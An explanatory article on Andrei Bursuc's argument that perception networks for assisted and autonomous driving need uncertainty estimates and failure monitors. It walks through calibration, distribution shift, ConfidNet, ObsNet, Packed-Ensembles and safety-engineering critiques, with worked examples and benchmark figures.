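# Andrei Bursuc on uncertainty and reliability as safety requirements for driving AI

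## Who is Andrei Bursuc, and what does he argue?

Andrei Bursuc is a computer vision researcher who works on perception for assisted and autonomous driving, the software that turns data from cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) into a description of the road. He is deputy scientific director of valeo.ai, the research lab of the car supplier Valeo, and an associate researcher in the Astra project team at Inria, the French national institute for digital science. Valeo.ai has about 25 researchers and doctoral students, according to Bursuc's *Foundation models in the automotive industry* (2024). According to his web page, Bursuc graduated in Bucharest in 2009, finished a doctorate on video retrieval in 2012, held postdoctoral posts at Inria and then worked at Safran Tech, an aeronautics lab. He has taught a deep learning course at École Polytechnique since 2019. ai-PULSE's speaker biography,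 *Andrei Bursuc* (2025), lists the reliability of neural networks first among his subjects. Much of his other work concerns self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, and foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks.

Readers have to piece together Bursuc's position on reliability from tutorial slides and joint papers. The first tutorial, *The Many Faces of Reliability of Deep Learning for Real-World Deployment* (2023), ran for a morning at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in Paris. Bursuc was its contact person and gave two of the talks, one on uncertainty estimation and ensembles and a ten-minute one on monitoring. The organisers used "reliability" as an umbrella term for uncertainty estimation, calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and robustness to changed conditions, because different groups of researchers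 had mostly studied these problems separately. The second tutorial, *A Bayesian Odyssey in Uncertainty*, was scheduled for 30 September 2024 at ECCV, the European computer vision conference (ECCV, 2024). Bursuc gave the introduction (Bursuc, 2024), and five colleagues taught the methods.

The joint papers are a weaker guide to his own views. Bursuc is not first author of any of the uncertainty papers on the list he keeps, while Gianni Franchi, one of the five, is first author of seven. Bursuc also speaks about subjects other than reliability. He spoke at the Paris conference ai-PULSE in 2025, and the abstract there that best fits his work, *Open & Repurposable*, is about open foundation models. It lists no speaker, but two of the models in it, Franca and VaViM, come from papers he co-wrote. Reliability appears only in its last sentence.

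### The argument of the 2024 introduction

Bursuc begins with "a decade of mad progress", which he illustrates with charts of rising scores on three public benchmarks, one each for image classification, object detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. If 100 pixels are sidewalk, and the network marks 80 pixels as sidewalk and gets 60 of those right, the score for sidewalk is 60/120, or 0.5. The score doesn't account for confidence, so a wrong pixel lowers it by the same amount whether the network gave its answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

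Bursuc then says that models this good would be useful in many real settings, but his next slide reads only "Yes, but ...". He objects that the models make numerous errors even in controlled tests and many more when conditions change. They are extremely brittle, their predictions are sometimes absurd, and they often give high confidence to wrong answers. By brittleness he means, for example, that specially constructed noise added to an image can fool a network, as he described a year earlier in *Performance monitoring* (Bursuc, 2023).

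Of these complaints, the one about confidence is the most serious, because other parts of a car can respond to a mistake if they are warned about it. It is also the best documented. At the 2023 tutorial, in *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, his colleague Dokania (2023) described networks as mostly accurate but "very confident even when wrong", and equally confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, included pictures that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labelled with more than 99.5% confidence.

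Bursuc attributes part of the problem to training sets that cover too little of what happens on the road. He considers two possible solutions, bigger models and more data, and raises questions about both. He asks whether bigger models will overfit (fit their training examples too closely), be overconfident, or generalise outside the training data. He also asks which data to add and how to find the rare cases that are missing.

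Bursuc leaves these questions open, and this is the weakest step in his argument because he doesn't show in the introduction that scale fails. He had given reasons to doubt that larger datasets would be enough a few months earlier, in his June 2024 talk on foundation models. He pointed out that the things a driving dataset depicts keep changing. Clothing fashions change, new types of vehicle appear, manufacturers upgrade their sensors, and a switch from halogen to LED headlamps alters how a whole scene looks at night. He argued that labelling everything afresh each time is infeasible. But in the same talk he gave a reason to favour bigger models, citing the fine-tuning of large pretrained networks as an effective way to get segmentation that generalises. His doubt in the introduction makes most sense as the modest claim that larger models and datasets may well help, but nobody can count on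 them to remove the errors, so the car still needs some way of telling when an error is likely.

Uncertainty estimation covers any method that gives each prediction a number for how far to trust it. Bursuc calls it "an essential function for improving reliability and safety" of systems that run on machine learning. He defines a good estimate as one that quantifies when we can trust the model's predictions, repeating the definition of Tran and colleagues almost word for word. He adds that these estimates can be used to avoid mistakes and to choose difficult data for people to label.

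### What sort of requirement this is

The word "essential" appears on a slide. *Make Me a BNN* (2024), a joint paper by Franchi, Bursuc and four others, uses a slightly stronger phrase in its abstract, "critical requirement". The valeo.ai research page *Robustness and uncertainty* has a line about as strong, that autonomous vehicles "must handle uncertainty", though this is the lab's wording rather than his own.

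These give reasons for researching uncertainty and building it into a product, but none is a requirement in the sense of a safety standard. They specify no error rate, no test procedure and no threshold beyond which the car must slow down or hand over control, and they leave open how good an estimate has to be. Bursuc also does not hold that uncertainty estimation is enough by itself. In the closing slides of *Trends and perspectives* (Bursuc, 2023), he recommended several layers of safety barriers, following the "Swiss cheese" picture of accident prevention, in which each slice has holes but the stack blocks most hazards.

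### Confidence and calibration

Almost every classifier produces the simplest uncertainty estimate without extra work. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 4 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for pedestrian give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the softmax confidence. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, softmax divides them among the classes the network was built with, even if the object in front of the camera belongs to none of them, as a mattress might.

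A confidence of 0.936 means "right 94 times in 100" only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Tran and colleagues explain this with weather forecasts. If it rained on 80% of the days for which a model predicted an 80% chance of rain, the model is perfectly calibrated at that level. If it rained on fewer, the model is overconfident.

The standard summary is the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another 40 have 0.60 and 0.55, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A model with a low error is not necessarily useful. In an example from the same tutorial, three cases out of ten are positive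 and a model gives every case a probability of 0.3, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another.

### Distribution shift

Calibration on familiar data says little about unfamiliar data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use; in symbols, the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y is no longer the same. Bursuc gives the same three forms as the 2020 tutorial:

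- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Snow on a familiar street is an example.
- Label shift: the classes become more or less frequent but look as they did before, as when a car moves from a motorway to a district full of cyclists.
- New classes: objects turn up that the training labels had no name for. Bursuc's slides show benchmarks of small road hazards and odd objects, including images from BRAVO, a segmentation challenge whose results he co-wrote.

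An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, such as an object from a new class. Researchers often score OOD detectors by the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), which is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the detector is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. A lower score is better. At an FPR95 of 45%, the detector would flag nearly half of the ordinary pixels.

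Tran and colleagues reported results on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs that other researchers had corrupted with increasing severity. As the corruption grew, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell, and the models made overconfident mistakes. This is awkward for Bursuc's argument because the estimates get worse under distribution shift, which is when he wants to use them.

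### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

The longest part of the 2024 introduction covers the sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguous or noisy inputs. Bursuc explains that classes that look alike often cause it in city scenes, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters, or road and sidewalk. It is also common at the edges of objects and in the distance, where the sensor captures too little detail to locate or recognise anything precisely. It also arises in forecasting, because a car at a junction may go several ways and further observation can't determine which. More training data of the same kind does not remove this uncertainty, though a network can learn to predict it and a better sensor can reduce it.

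Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. Its two sources are distribution shift and scarce data. Bursuc's example of scarce data is people, a familiar class, in poses missing from the training images. More training data reduces knowledge uncertainty, but in his words "not completely".

Bursuc measures the two kinds of uncertainty with a formula that requires more than one model. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, and so a single prediction per image. A Bayesian approach instead assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, with higher probabilities for sets that fit the training data well and seemed plausible beforehand. One then draws several sets and compares their predictions. Training several networks separately, as in a deep ensemble, is a simpler way to get multiple models, but the computation it requires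 has led Bursuc and others to look for more efficient ensembles.

The formula rests on entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when each has half. Then:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

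The first term is the total, or predictive, uncertainty. The second stands for data uncertainty, the doubt that each member has on its own. What remains after the subtraction is the doubt that comes from their disagreement, which information theorists call the mutual information between the label and the weights. Here are four made-up cases for two networks that must choose between pedestrian and cyclist:

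| Network A (pedestrian / cyclist) | Network B (pedestrian / cyclist) | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is ln 2. When both networks predict 50/50, both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous, so the knowledge uncertainty is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. If the networks instead give opposite classes a probability of 1, neither prediction is uncertain on its own, and all of the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty, ln 2 − 0 = ln 2. The third row has some of both kinds of uncertainty, as is usual.

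The last row is the dangerous one, because every column is zero even if both networks are wrong to put all their probability on pedestrian and the object is a fallen road sign. The formula measures disagreement, and networks that share an architecture and a training set can easily make the same mistake.

Bursuc acknowledges some of this. He calls the two sources "idealized" and warns that they are mixed in real data. He adds that a network's probabilities capture data uncertainty only if it has enough capacity, training time and training data. Most models do not fully meet this condition, he says, and he gives overconfidence as an example. The split is least reliable when a car meets something new, because the network then lacks sufficient training data.

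How much that matters depends on the use. Bursuc lists knowledge uncertainty for recognising distribution shift and deciding what new data to collect, data uncertainty for deciding when to fall back on another sensor or a human, and the total of the two for detecting failures. A monitor that only has to flag doubtful predictions therefore doesn't need to separate the two kinds. It doesn't need to use entropy either. An observer network, which is a second network trained to predict the errors of the first, produces a warning score directly.

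## Why must a perception model know when it fails?

Bursuc's 2023 monitoring slides show a chain of events that a safe car has to interrupt. In an unknown scenario, the perception model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. The driving software relies on that prediction and makes the car behave wrongly. For example, suppose a camera network mistakes the side of an overturned white trailer for open sky. The planning software receives the label "sky" with high confidence, and nothing in that input signals a need to brake. Better training makes such mistakes rarer. Failure prediction, deciding at run time whether a particular prediction is wrong, gives the car a chance to react to the mistakes that remain.

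A model's ability to flag its own errors can matter more than its accuracy. In an invented example, two models each make 1,000 predictions, and the car acts only on the ones that aren't flagged. Model A makes 50 errors and flags none of them, so the car acts on all 50. Model B makes 70 errors but flags 60 of them, along with 40 correct predictions. B is less accurate than A (93% against 95%), but the car acts on only 10 of its errors, which are 1.1% of the 900 predictions left unflagged.

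The example assumes, above all, that the car can respond safely and in time when B raises an alarm. If acting on an error does one unit of harm and responding to an alarm does *c* units, A does 50 units of harm and B, which raises 100 alarms, does 10 + 100*c*, so B is better only if *c* is below 0.4. Slowing down a little on an empty street probably meets that condition, but braking hard in front of a lorry may not. The example also treats all errors as equally harmful, although the ten that B doesn't flag could include the only pedestrian. Finally, it assumes a very good monitor, which catches 86% of the errors while flagging 4% of the correct predictions.

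Researchers have often scored monitors in a way that hides this trade-off. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that a method can earn a higher detection score by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. They recommend a measure that reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well its errors are detected. To compute it, one discards the predictions below a confidence cut-off, calculates the error rate among the rest, and averages this rate over all possible cut-offs.

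### What a car can do with a low confidence score

Patrick Pérez of valeo.ai gave the opening talk of the same tutorial. His slides, not Bursuc's, list what a system can do when a prediction is very uncertain:

- inform later stages of the software, or the prediction for the next moment
- change how it combines its sensors and make use of redundant ones
- raise an alarm
- give control to another system, or to a human if there is one in the loop
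- resort to an emergency fallback

The last two depend on how automated the car is. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review of run-time monitoring, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman write that at Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, an alert can trigger a handover. At Level 4, where the car can't count on a human, the alert can trigger a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over. The milder responses on Pérez's list make false alarms less disruptive, so a monitor that raises too many of them to be trusted with stopping the car might still help the car decide how much weight to give the camera.

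### ConfidNet: learning the probability of the true class

Bursuc prefers observer networks as monitors. His slides credit the idea to Corbière, Thome and colleagues' *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), a paper partly from valeo.ai that he did not co-write. Their network, ConfidNet, replaces the softmax confidence with a different target.

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability, and it tends to be high whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the network gives pedestrian 0.70, cyclist 0.25 and road 0.05. Its confidence is 0.70 whatever the object is. The probability it gives to the true class is also 0.70 if the object is a pedestrian, but only 0.25 if it is a cyclist. Ranking predictions by true-class probability instead of confidence therefore pushes errors towards the bottom, because their scores fall while those of correct predictions stay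 the same.

If the model assigns the true class a probability above 1/2, no other class can exceed it, so the prediction is right. If the probability is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values the prediction can be right or wrong, though Corbière and colleagues found little overlap between right and wrong predictions in practice.

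But a car on the road doesn't know the true class, so ConfidNet has to estimate the probability that the main network gives that class. The researchers first train the main network and freeze it. They then feed its internal features into a few extra layers that output a number between 0 and 1. They train those layers on labelled images to match the probability that the main network gave the true class. Finally, they fine-tune a copy of the layers that extract the features, so the main network's predictions stay the same.

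The gains on road scenes were small. On CamVid, a street segmentation dataset, ConfidNet had an FPR95 of 61.5%, against 63.9% for softmax confidence and 63.0% for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions. Jaeger and colleagues later tested ConfidNet and other methods on image classification under several kinds of distribution shift, and found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall. Their study didn't cover segmentation, but it shows that a target that is better in theory doesn't always give a better monitor on unfamiliar images.

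ConfidNet also has few mistakes to learn from, because an accurate network makes few on its training images. Corbière and colleagues tried training it on held-out images instead. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, this lowered their main error-detection score from 57% to 33%, because the small held-out set contained no more errors than the training set. They suggested generating errors artificially.

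### ObsNet: making the main network fail on purpose

Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, took up that idea for segmentation. Bursuc's slides put it as a question: what if we make the target network fail and learn from that? The training of their observer, ObsNet, goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained segmentation network.
2. Choose a region of random shape somewhere in a training image.
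3. Change the pixels in that region very slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error. In symbols, the new image is x + ε · sign(∇L) · Ω, where L is the network's loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, ε is the size of the change, and Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 outside.
4. Run the segmentation network on the altered image and record which pixels it now gets wrong.
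5. Train ObsNet to predict those wrong pixels from the image and from the segmentation network's internal features and output.

This "local adversarial attack" produces as many errors as the training needs. The altered patch stands in for an unknown object, which would also occupy one part of the scene. The attack is used only in training. On the road, ObsNet outputs a map of where the segmentation is likely to be wrong.

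A separate observer does not change the segmentation network's accuracy. When the researchers instead trained the segmentation network itself on the attacked images, its mIoU fell from 49.6% to 41.6% on one dataset and from 44.3% to 37.8% on another.

They tested ObsNet on three datasets. CamVid OOD is a set of real street photographs with an animal pasted into each of the 233 test images. StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator, with 250 kinds of odd object in its 1,500 test images, including dinosaurs and helicopters. BDD Anomaly consists of real photographs, and the researchers removed every image with a motorcycle or a train from the training set so that these would be unfamiliar in the 361 test images. They compared ObsNet with ten other methods. These are the FPR95 results for some of them, where lower is better:

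| Method | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| ConfidNet | 60.9 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 networks | 56.2 | 51.7 | 60.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 runs | 49.3 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet without attacks | 54.2 | 50.1 | 62.4 |
| ObsNet with attacks | 44.6 | 44.7 | 60.3 |

ObsNet has the best score in each column, but on BDD Anomaly it only ties with the ensemble and beats softmax by 3.2 points. Its large gains are on pasted animals and simulated objects, possibly because a pasted animal resembles an altered patch more than a motorcycle in ordinary traffic does. A stronger segmentation network didn't widen the gap on BDD Anomaly. In the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, ObsNet scored 58.8% with DeepLab v3+, against 60.3% for softmax. ObsNet did better on ordinary CamVid images with no strange objects, where the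 task is plain failure prediction. It scored 47.7% there, against 52.2% for ConfidNet and 61.9% for softmax.

The shape of the attacked region also made a difference. In a comparison on CamVid OOD from Bursuc's slides, attacking every pixel gave an FPR95 of 51.9%, attacking the pixels of one class 46.8%, a square patch 45.5% and a random shape 44.6%. Most of the benefit came from confining the attack to part of the image, and less than a point came from using random shapes instead of squares. Access to the main network's internal features mattered far more. Before any training on attacks, removing that access raised the FPR95 from 54.2% to 81.3%.

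At run time, ObsNet needs one extra pass through a network about as large as the segmentation network. That made it 21 times faster than Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs on the same graphics card, and it requires less computation than a large ensemble. But the extra pass roughly doubles the computation needed for segmentation alone, which Besnier and colleagues concede is "not ideal for real time applications".

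Bursuc himself lists further drawbacks. Observer networks need a dedicated training set and may not generalise to OOD inputs that were unavailable during training. ObsNet in particular can't locate the strange object precisely, and its generic score makes it hard to tell which type of uncertainty caused a warning. The attacks also may not be the best source of errors. In *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which Bursuc cites in his closing slides, ObsNet scored better when trained on generated images of outliers than on local attacks.

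### The objection from safety engineering

None of these scores measures safety. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht, two engineers from the car industry, complained that papers on uncertainty often cite safety as motivation but seldom explain the connection. They argued that safety is a property of a whole system, such as a car, so no technique can make a neural network safe by itself.

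Building a run-time safety mechanism, as they describe it, takes three steps. Engineers first list the faults that matter, then design a way to detect each one, and finally design a reaction to it. The list has to be more specific than "missed object". Missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle are separate faults, and so are errors of 5° and 10° in another car's heading. Engineers also have to measure the share of faults the detector catches, which ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls diagnostic coverage.

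ObsNet's results don't include that figure. An FPR95 over pixels gives a nearby truck far more weight than a distant child, and a generic error score doesn't indicate which fault has occurred. But the objection is also a reason to prefer failure prediction to other kinds of uncertainty estimation. Aravantinos and Schlicht say that a fault is either present or absent, so engineers need not settle what an uncertainty of 0.3 means. Engineers can instead set a threshold for each fault and count how many faults it catches. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this the most promising approach. An observer network fits it well, provided someone lists the faults first.

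That work is still at an early stage. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found that most research concerns detecting unsafe predictions and neglects the requirements before detection and the recovery after it. They illustrate the difficulty with a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Engineers can turn this goal into a simple check that the robot's braking distance is shorter than the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No comparable check on raw camera pixels would reveal that a car has overlooked a pedestrian. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that researchers have not yet systematically studied the hazards that the limitations of these networks create in driving perception. They propose a procedure that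 combines ISO 26262 with a cybersecurity standard.

Regulators may require perception models to have failure detection. According to *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, explicitly call for run-time monitoring in safety-critical AI. This gives Bursuc's claim more institutional backing than it had in 2023, though requiring a monitor isn't evidence that it works.

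### How well recent monitors work

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a frozen lidar detector on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four successive frames and predicts whether the detector has altogether missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead.

The detector's own softmax-style confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a frame with a missed object as riskier than a frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5, the detector's confidence scored 0.436, and TRIM scored 0.704. A missed object may produce no prediction at all, so there may be no low confidence score to flag it. Frames with misses also tended to contain more objects, which probably raised the highest confidence in the frame.

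TRIM needs little computation, since its final network runs in 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but it raises many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss, so TRIM would catch about 870 of them and raise about 3,870 false alarms. About 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. A car could not slow down at every such warning, and Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supporting signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

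Camera monitors have done better on some tests. Keser and Knoll's monitor reads several layers of an object detector and predicts whether the detector has missed anything in the frame. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, the monitor missed 3% of the faulty frames with one detector and 13% with another. On KITTI, a smaller set, it missed about 20% with both. An older, simpler monitor missed only 6% with one of the detectors on KITTI at the chosen threshold, although the new monitor ranked frames better across all thresholds. Some apparent false alarms came from labeling errors, as when the detector had correctly found distant cars that the annotators had left out.

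TRIM flags half of the good frames even when it catches 80% of misses, so it falls far short of the hypothetical model B, which catches 86% of errors with 4% false alarms. The argument that failure prediction can matter more than accuracy is sound, but its practical value depends on monitors much better than TRIM, or on responses mild enough that a car could make them constantly.

### Do the layers of protection fail together?

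A monitor can also fail on the very inputs that defeat the main model. Bursuc's answer is to stack several barriers in a "Swiss cheese" model, which his slide credits to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Each layer should also be precise because, according to that paper, people stop heeding detectors that raise many false alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

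How much a second safety technique helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), on AI safety in general, considers a technique that fails one time in 100. If a second technique fails equally often and independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if the second fails in half of the cases that defeat the first, both fail one time in 200, so adding it only halves the risk. To tell these situations apart, one has to know how often the second technique fails when the first has failed, not just how often it fails overall.

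ObsNet and its segmentation network are far from independent. They share a camera and a training set, and ObsNet starts from a copy of the segmentation network's weights. ObsNet needs the shared internal features to work well, as the jump to 81.3% without them showed, so the design gives up some independence for accuracy. Training on attacks partly counteracts this because it shows ObsNet cases where the segmentation network fails, but only failures that resemble the attacks.

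Other layers have less in common with the perception model. A car can compare its camera with its lidar or radar and treat disagreement as a warning, although Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring isn't always cost-effective. Different sensors can also share weaknesses, since heavy snow can blind a camera and scatter a lidar's beam at the same time. Another option is to monitor more of the chain that Bursuc drew. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that reads messages from perception, prediction, planning and control together, so it might notice dangerous behaviour that a perception monitor had missed, though it would still depend partly on what perception reports.

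## What makes an uncertainty estimate affordable in a car?

ObsNet roughly doubles the computation for each image, and many other methods need even more. The best-known ones compare the outputs of several networks or run one network several times on the same image. A car's computer has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, and it has to finish with one camera frame before the next arrives.

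An uncertainty estimate in a car has to run quickly on limited hardware, according to two papers Bursuc co-wrote. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022; Bursuc is sixth of seven authors) lists "computational efficiency under limited hardware resources" among the requirements for autonomous driving, along with accuracy, calibration and robustness. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (2022; Bursuc is third of six authors), Franchi, Yu and colleagues call for "real-time computational performance". They add that the best methods need a lot of computation, while the faster ones struggle to separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty.

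### Deep ensembles and their cost

Most of the methods that need less computation are designed to imitate the deep ensemble. To build one, developers train M networks with the same architecture on the same data, but start each from different random weights and show it the images in a different order. Each network ends up with a somewhat different solution. At run time, all M networks process the image, and the software averages their probabilities. Suppose three networks must choose between pedestrian and cyclist, and they assign pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble is less confident than any of its members.

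Each member needs its own memory and pass over the image, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members, M. In one of Laurent and colleagues' tests, a single ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 23.7 million weights and needs 1.30 billion multiply-add operations per image, while an ensemble of four has 94.8 million weights and needs 5.19 billion operations. Running the members in parallel on separate processors limits the delay but requires more hardware. On one desktop graphics card, Franchi and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds per image for a single segmentation network and 56 for a deep ensemble. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Developers can use fewer or smaller members, but according to Laurent and colleagues this makes the ensemble significantly worse.

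### How Packed-Ensembles works

Packed-Ensembles fits all the members of an ensemble inside one network. It uses grouped convolutions, a variant of the convolutional layers that are the main building block of many image networks. A standard convolutional layer takes in a stack of maps, called channels, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image, and produces new channels by sliding small filters over them. Every output channel draws on every input channel, so a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and connects each output channel only to the inputs in its own group.

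Laurent and colleagues build the ensemble as follows:

1. Multiply the number of channels in each layer by a widening factor, α.
2. Split the channels into M groups and keep the groups apart all the way to the output, so that each group is a small network with its own weights and its own prediction.
3. Optionally, divide each member's channels again into γ subgroups, which removes more connections.
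4. Train all the members together, and average their predictions at run time.

Each member has αC₁/M input channels and αC₂/M output channels, where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers in the original layer. With filters of width s, the packed layer has

M × (αC₁/M) × (αC₂/M) × s² / γ = C₁C₂s² × α²/(Mγ) weights.

With α = 2, M = 4 and γ = 1, the 64-channel layer becomes 128 channels in four groups of 32. Each group has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, for a total of 36,864, the same as the original layer. Four separate networks would have 147,456. In general, α = √M keeps the number of weights unchanged, while α = M makes every member full-sized and removes the saving. Raising γ to 2 halves the weights, although Laurent and colleagues lower γ wherever a group would otherwise have fewer than 64 channels.

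The number of multiplications is proportional to the number of weights, but the memory needed for intermediate results is not. The packed layer outputs 128 channels instead of 64, so the processor must store and move twice as many values.

Small members can work because large networks have spare capacity. When Laurent and colleagues made ResNet-50 narrower, it lost little accuracy and detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. The members also have to differ from one another, and different starting weights were enough to achieve this even though all the members trained on the same images in the same order. With identical starting weights and fully repeatable training, the members became copies of each other, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 77.6% instead of about 81%.

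### What Packed-Ensembles achieves

These results are for ResNet-50 with four members. The unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers in the CIFAR-100 test and of textures in the test on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Lower is better for calibration error and FPR95.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | FPR95 | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) |
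|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, single network | 78.3% | 0.089 | 57.6% | 23.7 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, Packed-Ensembles | 81.2% | 0.020 | 56.5% | 15.6 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 80.9% | 0.026 | 52.5% | 94.8 | 5.19 |
| ImageNet, single network | 77.8% | 0.121 | 68.6% | 25.6 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles | 77.9% | 0.180 | 43.7% | 59.1 | 9.29 |
| ImageNet, deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.233 | 62.1% | 102.4 | 16.36 |

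On CIFAR-100, Packed-Ensembles matches the deep ensemble in accuracy and calibration with 16% of the weights, though it barely improves on a single network at detecting house numbers. It also had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-100 images corrupted with blur, noise and simulated weather. For ImageNet, which is harder, the researchers had to raise α to 3, which made the packed network 2.3 times as large as a single one. It was no more accurate than the single network and worse calibrated, but far better at detecting textures.

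The method does worst when the original network is small. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 76.4% accuracy against 78.2% for the deep ensemble, and its FPR95 was two points worse than a single network's. Laurent and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 has too little capacity to divide for this task. This is a problem for cars, where tight hardware limits favour small networks.

The measured speeds are also less impressive than the operation counts. On a desktop RTX 3090 graphics card, using 16-bit numbers, a single ResNet-50 processed 5,718 images a second, Packed-Ensembles 3,440 and a deep ensemble 1,609. Packed-Ensembles was about twice as fast as the deep ensemble but 1.7 times slower than the single network, despite needing fewer operations. With 32-bit numbers it was 2.5 times slower than the single network, and it took longer to train than the deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues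 suspect that moving data, not arithmetic, limits the speed of grouped convolutions.

They tested the method on classification and simple numerical prediction, not on road scenes, and write that it "is not ready for deployment in safety-critical systems".

### A single pass, or a converted network

LDU, a method from Franchi, Yu and colleagues, estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It adds a layer near the end of the segmentation network that compares the network's features with a set of learned reference points, or prototypes. The resulting similarities go to the ordinary classifier and to a small extra network, which learns to predict the classifier's error. An observer network also predicts the main network's error, but LDU reuses features that the main network has already computed, so it needs only one pass. Additional terms in the training objective push the prototypes apart, because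 they would carry no information if they were all in the same place.

LDU took 14 milliseconds per image, the same as the plain segmentation network. On BDD Anomaly, the dataset with unfamiliar motorcycles and trains, its FPR95 was 26.2%, against 27.7% for softmax confidence and 25.0% for a deep ensemble. (Softmax did far worse in the ObsNet experiments, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.) LDU thus achieved about half of the ensemble's improvement over softmax with almost no extra time, but even the ensemble improved by less than three points. Franchi and colleagues also concede that they have no theoretical guarantee that the predicted uncertainty is correct.

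Many developers already have a trained network and would rather not train a new one from scratch. In *Make Me a BNN*, Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2023) convert such a network into an approximately Bayesian one. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which bring each channel to a standard scale, multiply it by a learned factor and add a learned offset. The conversion multiplies the factor by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise. The researchers then briefly retrain only the factors and offsets, and repeat this to obtain three or four versions of the network.

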